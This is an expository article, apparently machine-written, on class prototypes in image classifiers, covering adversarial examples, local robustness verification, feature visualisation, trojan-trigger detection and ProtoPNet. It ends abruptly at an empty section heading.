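# Class prototypes in image classifiers: what they show, and how checking them differs from checking robustness around single images

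## Classifiers, class prototypes and robustness: the background

A class prototype is an image, or a point in a network's internal space, that stands for a whole class of images, such as the handwritten digit 7 or the category "hen". Many researchers use prototypes to see what an image classifier has learned. A smaller group works in formal verification, which proves properties of programs instead of testing them. They use prototypes to define which images are meaningful to people, so that they can check a classifier without starting from a list of test images. In *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) describe the difference as fundamental, because verification with prototypes aims to cover all the meaningful images of a class, while the usual kind covers images close to particular examples. Whether a prototype can serve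 this purpose depends on how it was made and on what the check proves.

### What an image classifier computes

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is typically a neural network: layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, whose weights come from training on labelled images. It turns the list into one score per class, so ten scores for ten digits, and the highest score wins. Write $f(x)_i$ for the score that image $x$ gets for class $i$. The classifier's answer is then

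$$F(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i .$$

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. At a boundary point $y$ between classes $i$ and $j$, the two classes tie for the highest score, so $f(y)_i = f(y)_j \ge f(y)_k$ for every other class $k$. Nearly all images in the space look like static. The classifier labels these too, because some class always has the highest score, and much of the boundary lies among images in which no person would see a digit.

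### Adversarial examples and distance

Decision boundaries also run very close to ordinary images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image. An altered image that looks the same to a person but that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the classifier's answer.

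Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If each value moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With weights of the same average size, such a change raises the score 192 times as much for a 224 by 224 colour photograph as for an MNIST digit, because the photograph has 192 times as many values.

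The weakness can arise without bad training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that, with high probability, a typical input $x$ of $d$ numbers has an adversarial example at a distance of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and that a single step along the gradient reaches one. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, a very common choice.

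The distance between an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$ is commonly measured in one of two ways. The max norm, $\|x-x'\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, $\|x-x'\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can differ on which of two changes is larger. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the max norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. Benchmarks mostly fix a small max-norm budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps of the 8-bit scale. The most robust model listed for that budget in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images,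 so the robust model's protection is partial and comes with lower accuracy on those images.

Neither norm measures how close two images are in meaning. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, call it well known that pixel distances measure the similarity of images poorly. A 7 shifted sideways by a few pixels is far from the original in both norms, though it is plainly the same 7. Small distances are safer to reason with, because if no pixel has changed visibly, the meaning has presumably not changed either.

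### Four kinds of prototype

The word "prototype" has several meanings. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, traces it from classical pattern recognition, where a prototype could be a training sample, the centre of a class or a vector learned from data, to present-day networks that compare inputs with learned points in an internal space. Four kinds of prototype are relevant here, and they differ in whether they describe the training data or the classifier.

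A decoded prototype comes from an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $E$ squeezes an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds an image from the code. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - D(E(x))\|_2$, so the code has to keep whatever matters most for redrawing the picture. Zhang and colleagues compress the 784 numbers of an MNIST digit into 64. To get the prototype of class $i$, they average the codes of all its training images $X_i$ and decode the average:

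$$c_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} E(x), \qquad P_i = D(c_i).$$

These formulas do not include the classifier. A decoded prototype describes the training data as this autoencoder compresses it, so two classifiers that disagreed about every 7 in the test set would still have the same prototype of 7.

A synthesised prototype, by contrast, is computed from a trained classifier without using any training images. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels until the classifier gives the chosen class $c$ a very high score, so that the result approximates $\arg\max_x f(x)_c$. It adds a condition meant to keep the network's internal response close to its response to natural images. The resulting prototype shows what the classifier associates with the class, including any features that a person would not.

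Part prototypes stand for pieces of an object, such as a beak or a wing bar. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the models that use them, distinguishes these prototypical parts from prototypes, which represent whole objects. The original design is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). It learns a set of internal vectors, ten per class in the paper's experiments, and then replaces each vector with that of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The scores for a new image depend only on how closely its patches match these vectors. A part prototype is therefore both a piece of training data that the user can see and a vector that the classifier uses to compute its scores.

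In a nearest-prototype classifier the stored prototypes, together with a distance $d$, are the whole decision rule. Each stored prototype $w$ carries a class label, and an input $z$ gets the label of the closest one:

$$F(z) = \arg\min_{i}\ \min_{w \in W_i} d(z, w),$$

where $W_i$ holds the prototypes of class $i$. These prototypes describe the classifier completely. How well they describe the data depends on their origin. Voráček and Hein point out that storing the entire training set gives the familiar nearest-neighbour method, while prototypes learned for accuracy need not coincide with any training image. There is a complication with photographs, where raw pixel distances separate the classes badly. Many recent designs first pass the image through a network and compare it with the prototypes in that network's internal space. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers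 via Lipschitz Training*, warn that a guarantee about distances in the internal space need not hold for pixels, because an unconstrained network can stretch a minute change in the image into a large one inside. Comparison with prototypes is also no certificate of clarity. Le and colleagues hold that it does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier.

### Local robustness and what a verifier proves

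Local robustness, also called instance-level robustness, is a property of a classifier at one image. In the form that Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use, the classifier $F$ is robust at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

$$\text{for every image } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon:\quad F(x') = F(x).$$

Here $p$ is $\infty$ for the max norm or 2 for the Euclidean norm, and the set of images within the radius is called the ball around $x$. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the classifier's answer to be the correct label throughout the ball. The two definitions differ only when the classifier mislabels $x$ itself. For example, a classifier that labels an image of a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every other image in the ball, meets the definition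 of Le and Cao but not the stricter one. The largest radius that works for a given classifier depends on the point, as Khan and colleagues stress.

Robustness around an image is hard to check because it must hold for every small change to that image. If each pixel of an MNIST digit can stay the same or move one 8-bit step up or down, there are $3^{784}$ variants, roughly 1 followed by 374 zeros. Testing can cover only a few of them, and random sampling is a poor way to find the dangerous ones, because random changes tend to cancel out in the network's weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a related effect in training. Networks trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. A deliberate attack is a far better test than random noise,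 but a failed attack does not prove the network robust, since a better attack may still succeed.

A verifier uses the network's weights to analyse the whole ball at once. It returns a proof that the property holds, a concrete counterexample, or no decision (*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, 2025). *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls a verifier "complete" only if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. The proof applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about this difference.

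Verification can reveal large differences between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random starting point. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they then tried to prove robustness at a radius of 0.007 around each of 100 test images. The proof succeeded for an average of 54.3 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9.

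All of these proofs concern balls around listed images. Most verifiers check one ball at a time, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), although a network's designer would ideally know about every ball that matters. Proving robustness around one very typical image does not prove it for the whole class.

### A two-pixel example

A toy case is enough to test that idea. Its images have two pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, so all possible images fill a square. The classifier scores class A as pixel 1 minus pixel 2, and class B as pixel 2 minus pixel 1. It answers A when pixel 1 is greater than pixel 2, and its decision boundary is the diagonal where the two pixels are equal. We also assume that this rule is correct, so the classifier makes no mistakes on any image.

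Suppose the prototype of class A is (0.8, 0.2). The most damaging change lowers pixel 1 and raises pixel 2 by the same amount, and the two meet at 0.5 when that amount reaches 0.3. The prototype therefore stays in class A if each pixel changes by less than 0.3. The image (0.55, 0.45) is also in class A, but its pixels meet after a change of only 0.05. In general, the limit is half the gap between the two pixels. Voráček and Hein's formula for the distance from a point to the boundary gives the same numbers if this classifier is built as a nearest-prototype classifier that stores (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.8) for B.

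The guarantee at the prototype also covers some nearby images. The image (0.55, 0.45) lies 0.25 away in the max norm, inside the proved ball, so the proof shows that its answer is A. But it guarantees that answer only against further changes of up to 0.05, the difference between 0.3 and 0.25. Another member of the class, (0.4, 0.3), lies outside the ball, so the proof gives no information about it. If the images of class A were spread evenly over their half of the square, 84% of them would have a smaller limit than the prototype.

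So a result at the prototype does not carry over to the class, even when the classifier is perfect and the prototype is a good example of an A. Checking a larger ball around the prototype does not solve this, because at a radius of 0.35 the ball includes (0.45, 0.55), which is a B. The robustness property then fails even though the classifier labels that point correctly.

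## Prototypes extracted from a trained classifier and what they reveal

The search that produces a synthesised prototype keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, whereas training does the reverse. Researchers call this technique activation maximisation and the images it produces feature visualisations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. It works for any unit inside a network, and applying it to a class score produces a class prototype.

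### From noise to a prototype

The search starts from an image of random pixel values. The classifier computes the score of the chosen class $c$, and a backward pass through the network then gives the gradient, which is how much the score would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The program moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)_c .$$

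Here $\eta$ is the step size. Tagade and Rumbelow take 512 steps for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

In this bare form the search fails, for the same reason that adversarial examples exist: the score becomes very high while the image still looks like static. Practitioners therefore constrain the search. A smoothness penalty makes large differences between neighbouring pixels costly, which suppresses fine-grained noise. Random transformations remove noise in another way. Before each step the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by random amounts, and it computes the gradient on the altered copy. Noise that depends on an exact alignment with the weights stops working when the image turns by 20 degrees, whereas the outline of a goldfish still looks like a goldfish. With both constraints, the objective is

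$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[-f(T(x))_c\big] + \lambda R(x),$$

where $T$ is a random transformation, $R(x)$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Tagade and Rumbelow warn that careless constraints produce attractive pictures with little information about what the classifier learned. *Fill in the blanks* (2024) describes how the field moved from adjusting pixels to searching the internal codes of generative models, which requires training a separate model. The risk is greatest when a second network like this supplies the realism, because a good image generator will produce something realistic for almost any classifier. A realistic result is therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

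### Does the network process a prototype like a photograph?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed checking a synthesised image by the units it activates in the network, rather than by how it looks to people. If a synthesised cat shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in every layer. To compare two images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the unit activations in a given layer. They scaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

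They applied the check to InceptionV1, a standard network for photographs, using the visualisation method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat had about as much in common with real cats as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation to do better on this check. It first adjusts the random image until the network gives every class about the same probability, so that the search starts unbiased. It then raises the chosen class's score, using a smoothness penalty and random transformations. It changes the pixels directly rather than changing the image's spatial frequencies as the 2017 method does, which Tagade and Rumbelow found made the results less representative. To set the strength of the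 transformations, they tried 125 combinations on one class, goldfish, and kept the one whose prototype produced an internal response in the network closest to that produced by photographs.

The test used 11 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 photographs per class. In each layer, the photographs' activations were averaged, and the prototype's distance from this average was compared with that of a typical photograph. Measured by the sum of absolute differences, the prototype was closer in 55 of 67 layers of the network ResNet-18 and in 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1. Measured by rank correlation, it was closer in fewer layers, 38 of 67 in ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 in InceptionV1.

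Averaged over the layers of ResNet-18, the correlation with the class average was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. Tagade and Rumbelow also made three images with the 2017 method, which scored 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute. All three are below the 0.41 average for photographs of other classes. Prototype Generation scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54 on the same classes.

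The improvement over the 2017 method is large, but two things weaken the claim that the prototypes are natural. First, the transformation settings came from a search for high path similarity, which is also what the test measures, although the search used goldfish, which was not one of the 11 test classes. The search also used photographs, so the method is not wholly independent of data. Second, being closer to the average than real photographs are is not clearly an advantage for a prototype. A photograph of a flute differs from the average because it shows a particular flute, and the class is made up of such individual instruments.

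### Predicting mistakes from a prototype

A more practical test is whether someone can use a prototype to predict errors on new images. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this with two ImageNet classes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had only a faint face. They therefore predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people and would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible.

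Both predictions were correct. On pictures from the internet, the network recognised 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people. It classified 92.3% of mortarboards correctly when there was no face in the picture and 70.5% when there was one. With a face, its average probability for "academic gown" also rose from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of these pictures contained a gown. When Tagade and Rumbelow inspected the ImageNet training images, they found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented.

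The gown result is weaker than it looks, because Tagade and Rumbelow describe only 50 images per group. A gap of 12.5 percentage points then has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. (A score of 72.5% is not possible on exactly 50 images, so the actual number of images must have been slightly different.) The mortarboard result is better evidence, with a gap of 22 points and a clear shift of probability towards the predicted wrong class. It also shows why prototypes are useful, since a test set without faces next to mortarboards would not have revealed the problem.

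### Finding planted triggers

Such predictions are hard to score for natural errors because nobody has a complete list of a network's faults. Researchers can instead plant faults themselves. They train a network to give a particular wrong answer when a particular feature, the trigger, is present, and then test whether people can find the trigger with an interpretability tool.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report a contest of this kind in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The network had 12 known triggers. Four were patches, such as a smiley pasted onto the picture, four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which tended to make the network answer "cicada". For each trigger, a contestant's method had to produce ten images or captions. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who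 chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would identify the trigger 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%.

The network also had four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, which contestants could look for using any method. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks the four featured methods as follows.

| Method | Place on the 12 known triggers | Secret triggers found |
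|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, a new record | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |

Prototype Generation ranked last with the public, but its creators identified three of the four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot and a chair. They mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. So the images contained usable information, at least for experts.

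Tagade and Rumbelow explain in their part of the competition report that a network trained to recognise a goose from thousands of photographs has many natural goose features to draw on. A search for the highest score favours the strongest features, so a weaker trigger does not appear in the resulting image. They tried a different objective in place of the plain score and rewarded variety among the images, but natural features still tended to appear instead of the triggers. They concluded that the method may be hard to use for finding triggers on a large scale. Outside the contest too, a synthesised prototype shows what raises a score most and may leave out other features that also raise it.

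All three methods that ranked higher had some way of removing the ordinary features of the class. RFLA-Gen2, from Yun and colleagues, trains an image generator to make patches that push the classifier towards the target class, and penalises patches that resemble that class. FEUD, from Moore and colleagues, also steers its first estimate of the trigger away from the target class, then describes the estimate in words and redraws it with a generative model. Nicolson's TextCAVs lists concepts that affect the suspect network's class score but not that of a normal ImageNet network, and produces no images. Both TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 compare the suspect network with a clean one, which an investigator may not have.

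*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that methods with strong built-in assumptions about images would do well because the triggers were recognisable to people. The winner's use of an image generator fits that prediction. Such methods may not have the same advantage with faults that don't resemble anything familiar, and Casper and colleagues suggest that Prototype Generation, which makes very weak assumptions, may be particularly suited to uncommon features. Style triggers remained hard for every method.

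Attribution methods, the obvious alternative to synthesis, did poorly on the same benchmark. They highlight the pixels that influenced the classifier's answer for a given image. The organisers tested 16 of them by how closely the highlights matched the trigger's position. Some beat a plain edge detector, but not by much, according to MIT CSAIL's *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. These methods also need an image that already contains the trigger.

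Later work has continued in the direction of stronger image models. *DISTIL* (2025) searches for triggers without any clean data, using a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the suspect classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class and away from a source class, by raising

$$\log \frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x)} ,$$

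and the program adds extra random noise, which makes it harder for the search to settle on an adversarial pattern.

### Judging a classifier without test data

Prototypes can also be used in calculations, without anyone looking at them. *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data* (Dean and Sarkar, 2023) considers a buyer who has a classifier's weights but no test images, perhaps because the data are private. It proposes two measures of the classifier's quality that use only synthesised prototypes.

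To make the prototype $p^k$ of class $k$, they start from random pixels and minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single target class is $-\log f_k(p)$, where $f_k(p)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$:

$$p \leftarrow p - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_p \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_p \mathcal{L}\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log f_k(p).$$

The prototypes are made without a smoothness penalty or random transformations, since the image does not have to make sense to anyone. The method needs only the prototype's feature vector $g(p^k)$, the activations of the last layer before the class scores, which has 512 numbers in the paper's version of ResNet-18. In a well-trained network, the prototype activates the most important units for its class far more strongly than real training images do, so it is closer to a caricature than to a typical example.

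Their accuracy measure is the average dissimilarity between the prototypes of the $K$ classes:

$$\mathcal{M}_g = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \cos\big(g(p^a),\, g(p^b)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have no active units in common. The idea is that a better classifier relies on more distinct features for each class. For the robustness measure they attack every prototype with DeepFool, a method for finding a nearby image that the classifier assigns to another class, and compare the features of the prototype with those of the altered image:

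$$\mathcal{M}_{adv} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(g(p^k),\, g(p^k_{adv})\big).$$

They trained one network on each of three photograph datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. Each network started with a quarter of the training images and received more every 100 passes through the data until it had all of them. At seven checkpoints, they computed both measures and test accuracy. The table gives the first and last values, and the correlation of each measure with test accuracy over the seven checkpoints.

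| Data set | Test accuracy | $\mathcal{M}_g$ | Correlation | $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% to 94.0% | 0.783 to 0.829 | 0.99 | 0.323 to 0.372 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6% to 72.3% | 0.707 to 0.811 | 0.97 | 0.306 to 0.426 | 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.8% to 53.1% | 0.709 to 0.845 | 0.97 | 0.307 to 0.495 | 0.91 |

These correlations are high, but they come from seven snapshots of a single network per data set, and training time and the amount of training data increased together across the snapshots. Anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy in this design. A buyer wants to compare networks that different people trained in different ways, which is harder.

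Scores on the accuracy measure also can't be compared reliably between tasks. The final Tiny ImageNet network, which is right about half the time, scores higher than the final CIFAR-10 network, which is right 94% of the time. This is partly because the average includes each prototype's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so $\mathcal{M}_g$ cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes and 0.995 for 200. Dean and Sarkar suggest that a well-trained network should reach 0.8, but a CIFAR-10 network with 88.5% accuracy scores 0.794, while a Tiny ImageNet network with 50.9% accuracy scores 0.816.

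The robustness measure has even less support. Dean and Sarkar advise buyers who worry about attacks to choose the network with the highest $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$, but they compared it only with accuracy on unaltered images, not with measured robustness, and left the comparison of robust and ordinary networks to future work. There is reason to doubt that $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$ would track robustness, because it measures how far the features change, while robustness depends on how far the pixels must change before the network's answer does. If a tiny change to the pixels greatly changes the features, the network is fragile but still gets a high score.

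### Can the images mislead?

A buyer must also consider that the seller may be dishonest. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. In one demonstration, they rearranged the visualisations of all the class units of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, they made all 512 units of one layer in a different network produce nearly identical images, with no change in accuracy. Both demonstrations work because synthesised images differ from photographs, so a network can respond differently to each. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether such deception will become a realistic threat, but they advise against relying on feature visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained, which is what Dean and Sarkar's buyer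 would be doing.

Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical objection also applies to networks that have not been manipulated. Suppose someone knows the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring possible images, along with their scores, and wants to predict the score of a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the network is known to have been trained. For every network, there is another with the same highest and lowest points on which the prediction is off by at least half the range. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image scores closer to the top or the bottom.

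The two-pixel images from the background section are enough to see why. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the pixel values, and consider two scoring rules for class A:

$$s(p) = 0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,(1-p_2), \qquad s'(p) = 0.1\,p_1 + 0.9\,(1-p_2).$$

Both $s$ and $s'$ reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so activation maximisation gives the same prototype for both. But $s$ depends almost entirely on pixel 1 and $s'$ almost entirely on pixel 2. An all-white image, (1, 1), scores 0.9 under $s$ and 0.1 under $s'$. Different rules can therefore share a prototype even when they are weighted sums, which are far simpler than a neural network.

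Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness. Two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on a later one, yet people still use test sets. They present prototypes as a complement to accuracy figures and offer no guarantee. They also point to their better results on the check for natural processing, but Geirhos and colleagues had already described that check as necessary but not sufficient. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not address deliberate manipulation.

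The reply is fair for ordinary use. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and a method without guarantees can still often be right, as it was with the mortarboards and three of the four secret triggers. In each of those cases, however, someone checked the prediction against real images or a known answer. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and examining them alongside real images from the data.

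Some recent methods use real images to guide the synthesis. *VITAL* (2025) selects its reference images from the ImageNet training data. It evaluates the resulting visualisations by counting how often CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text, assigns them to the intended class. This measures whether another network can recognise the image, but does not show whether the image faithfully describes the classifier under study.

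### Prototypes of how a classifier uses its features

A prototype can also summarise how a classifier reaches its answers on real training images, without any image synthesis. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this prototypical concept-based explanations. Its prototypes are internal vectors that depend on both the classifier and the data.

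Each training image of a class has a relevance vector, which records how much each unit in a chosen layer contributes to the class score. A unit can be active but have low relevance, for example because it responds to the sky in a photograph of a bird. The usual way to compute these contributions is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that produced it.

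The relevance vectors of a class often form several clusters. Dreyer and colleagues describe them with a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

Here $\nu$ is a relevance vector, $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of cluster $i$ in class $k$, and $\Sigma_i^k$ describes the cluster's spread. Each centre $\mu_i^k$ is a prototype, illustrated by the training image closest to it. For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which features the classifier relied on more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, the classifier relied much more than usual on water and much less than usual on the colour red.

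Much of what they found on ImageNet concerned the data as much as the classifier:

- Classes with similar prototypes formed sensible groups, such as fish and birds. The prototypes of the brambling and the robin were 80% similar: both used orange-brown colouring, but a spotted grey and white texture counted only towards the brambling.
- Within a class, separate prototypes corresponded to different types of hen or different habitats of the ice bear.
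- Some prototypes exposed wrong labels, with tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car".
- Others exposed shortcuts. The most characteristic feature of "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark over the whole image, and a cluster of pictures of cats in boxes had led the classifier to count cat features as evidence for a carton.
- Low-resolution training images had turned blur into evidence for milk cans and ties. When the classifier mistook a blurry picture from another data set for a Windsor tie, the prototype revealed blur as the reason.

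Dreyer and colleagues picked out these examples by inspection, so the examples do not show how common such faults are. Their measurements do support using relevance rather than plain activation. In one test, they matched new images from eight related animal classes to the nearest class prototype, where chance accuracy is 12.5%. Relevance vectors gave the correct class for 56%, 67% and 71% of images in three network designs, while activations did so for at most 28%, 42% and 36%. The advantage was much smaller in the test that bears most directly on whether a prototype captures what the classifier depends on. In that test, they switched off the units that a prototype marked as important and measured how far the class score fell. The result for the network VGG-16 was 12.2 with relevance and 11.9 with the better kind of activation.

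The method needs the training images, so Dean and Sarkar's buyer cannot use it. It also needs enough images per class, because estimates of a cluster's spread become unstable with few examples. The user has to choose the number of prototypes in advance, and in the "carton" class, the cats in boxes got their own prototype only after Dreyer and colleagues raised that number.

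## What makes a prototype meaningful to people

People recognise a carton by the box, while the classifier in Dreyer and colleagues' study also used a watermark, so people and a classifier can agree on a label for partly different reasons. This is easy to overlook when someone calls a prototype meaningful, or says it has explicit semantics, as Zhang and colleagues do of their decoded prototypes. Such descriptions can conflate three claims: that people can tell the class from the image, that the classifier assigns the image to that class, and that what people see in the image also produces the classifier's score.

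### How the three claims come apart

People can still recognize the panda in the altered photograph from the background section, but the classifier mislabels it. The same could happen with a decoded prototype, because it is made without using the classifier.

A classifier can also be confident about an image in which people recognise nothing, so its confidence is no evidence that a person would see anything there. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took networks that performed well on ImageNet or MNIST and searched for images with high class scores. They used either the gradient or an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of images and keeps the best. The search produced images that people could not recognise at all but that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence, such as static labelled as a lion. Those networks are old,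 but an unconstrained search still has the same problem.

A prototype can match an image from another class because the two classes share a feature. Suppose a bird classifier stores a patch showing a pelican's orange beak and responds to the beak's colour and shape, as a person would expect. Another bird with a similar beak then matches the patch for the same reason, though neither the person nor the classifier would identify that bird as a pelican.

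Recognition and classification are easy to test by showing the image to people and running the classifier on it. It is harder to establish that the features people see in a prototype are the ones the classifier uses, because a network's weights do not list the features they respond to. Part-prototype networks are a good test case because they are designed to display the same features they use in computation. If the two sets of features differ there, the claim that they match needs even more support for prototypes made separately from the classifier.

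### How ProtoPNet reaches its answer

ProtoPNet first passes the image through a convolutional network. In a typical version, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, with 128 numbers in each. These 49 vectors, $z_1, \dots, z_{49}$, are the patch embeddings. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. The network finds the patch embedding closest to it and converts the squared distance into a similarity score:

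$$d_j = \min_i \|z_i - p_j\|_2^2, \qquad g_j = \log\frac{d_j + 1}{d_j + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Very close matches therefore count for far more than moderate ones. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the similarities, $s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$.

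Training has three steps. Gradient descent first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes while the weights $w_{kj}$ stay fixed. Besides the classification error, it reduces the distance from each training image to the nearest prototype of its own class and increases the distance to prototypes of other classes. The second step, called projection, is the replacement with a training patch mentioned in the background section:

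$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \|z - p_j\|_2 .$$

This can cost some accuracy. The last step fits the weights $w_{kj}$ with everything else fixed.

Chen and colleagues compare this procedure to how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult cases by pointing to typical parts. Elhadri and colleagues list why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the answer depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The formulas guarantee the first two properties but not the third, because a 128-number vector may encode something quite different from what a person notices in the corresponding patch.

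The patch on the screen also comes from a separate step, which does not affect the class scores. For each prototype, the program smoothly enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of values.

Later networks keep the general idea. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree in which each node tests for one prototype. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. PIPNet treats each channel of the network's output as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors.

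### Which property of the patch produces the match

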